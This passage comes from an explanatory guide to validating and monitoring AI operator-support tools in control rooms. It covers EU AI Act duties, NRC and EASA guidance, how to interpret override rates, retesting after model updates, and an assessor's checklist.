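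The same amendment weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI, not just high-risk systems. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level. A certificate from a general AI course therefore proves little about whether an operator can supervise a particular tool.

### Guidance for particular industries

The NRC's guidance goes further than the Act because it requires evidence of how crews perform. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) updated NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing displays and controls, in January, but the new edition still refers reviewers to the 2012 revision of NUREG-0711 for the detailed procedure. For new types of reactor, the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes how to focus reviews on the human actions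 that matter most for safety. An assessor should make sure that a tool is not left out of such a review just because it only gives advice, since wrong advice can disrupt an important action.

*Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System* (Lee, 2026) recommends defining exactly which events a support system can diagnose and under what plant conditions. The validation team can also use this definition to list its test scenarios, which should include events near the limits of the defined range and at least one outside it.

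In aviation, an assessor can use EASA's scale to help decide what to test. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) explains that a collaborative AI needs to share situational awareness with the user, but a cooperative one does not. If a supplier calls its AI collaborative, the assessor can ask for evidence that the controller and the software still have the same picture of the traffic when plans change. The paper also proposes requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. It illustrates them with a cockpit example, so a control centre would have to adapt them.

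Norway's petroleum rules require companies to use ISO 11064, the standard for control centres. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, argue that this kind of legal requirement makes companies take human factors seriously. They also note that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. An assessor should ask for measured response times for any design that allows operators much less time than this, although ten minutes is not a legal limit.

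| Law or guidance | What it asks a company to show about operators | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | They can understand, monitor, override and stop the AI | Enough time, acceptable load and sufficient awareness |
| AI Act, Article 26 | They have competence, training, authority and support | How to test competence, and how many people are enough |
| NUREG-0711 | Crews do their tasks in time, with good awareness and an acceptable load | The number of crews, and numerical limits for load and awareness |
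| EASA's scale for AI | Nothing by itself, but it defines the relationship that a test should examine | How well a person and an AI must share awareness |
| EU draft guidelines on grids | Nothing directly, since they help decide whether a tool is high-risk | How to treat a tool that operators come to depend on |

### Monitoring after the room opens

Validation shows only how well the control room works on the day of the test. Afterwards, operators get used to the AI, experienced staff leave and the process changes, so the company should keep measuring how well operators supervise the software.

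The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject or change, is easy to record but hard to interpret. In this invented example, experts later review every recommendation from two months:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 400 | 400 |
| Overridden | 32 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 16 | 8 |

The override rate fell from 8% in January to 3% in June. The AI was wrong just as often in June, but operators caught only 40% of its errors, down from 80%, so the lower override rate is not evidence that the tool deserved more confidence. If reviewing every recommendation would take too long, experts can review a random sample. The sample has to include recommendations that operators accepted and that caused no trouble, because missed errors can be among them.

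The company should compare the slowest tenth of response times with the time available to respond. Most times recorded in live operation will come from minor faults, so regular simulator sessions have to cover the serious ones.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In an AI-supported control room, this includes cases where an operator accepted wrong advice from the AI but an automatic shutdown prevented harm. Logs may not show that an operator noticed an error only by luck, so the company depends on people reporting it. Johnsen and Park credit aviation's safety record partly to its "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but remain accountable for gross negligence.

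The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs is not enough to compare one winter with the next, but a company can keep monthly totals for longer and delete the details that identify individual operators.

### Retesting after a model update

An update can make operators' knowledge of the AI's weaknesses out of date. If the old version often confused two faults, operators may have learned to check for that, but the new version may distinguish those faults and confuse two others.

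After each update, the team should replay recorded events through the old and new versions and list every recommendation that has changed in content or timing. Operators then need a short simulator session on the changes, which should include any new errors the team has found and some examples of wrong, late and missing advice. The team should keep the old version ready in case it has to withdraw the new one.

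Some updates need a full validation. The NRC asks reviewers to consider one whenever a change could alter operators' tasks, make their work faster, more complex or more demanding, or harm performance by affecting displays and procedures. An AI that previously only sorted alarms and now recommends actions meets this test. Small updates can also add up to a large change, so the team should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full validation, as well as with the version just before it.

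### A one-page checklist

| Check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The AI's role is clear | A list of the events and plant conditions it covers, and what it may do by itself |
| Operators have enough time | Measured times, including slow responses and time to check the advice |
| The test is independent | A validation team with no part in the design |
| The crews are typical | Ordinary operators, with some runs at minimum staffing |
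| The team set the pass criteria first | A dated plan with a reason for each criterion |
| The AI's failures are covered | Runs with correct, wrong, late and missing advice |
| Conditions are realistic | Alarm floods, sudden rushes after quiet periods, and night sessions |
| The room works without the AI | A successful takeover with the staff actually on duty |
| Every failure has an explanation | A record of the cause, the correction and the repeat test |
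| Safety claims match the evidence | The number of independent trials and the upper bound on the failure rate |
| The legal position is clear | The AI's risk class, installation date and later changes |
| Operators have real authority | Written permission to override or stop the AI, and runs in which they did so |
| Monitoring can reveal missed errors | Expert review of accepted as well as rejected advice |
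| Updates are under control | A comparison with the last validated version, a session with operators and a way back to the old version |
| Someone can suspend the AI | A named person on every shift and a rule for when to act |
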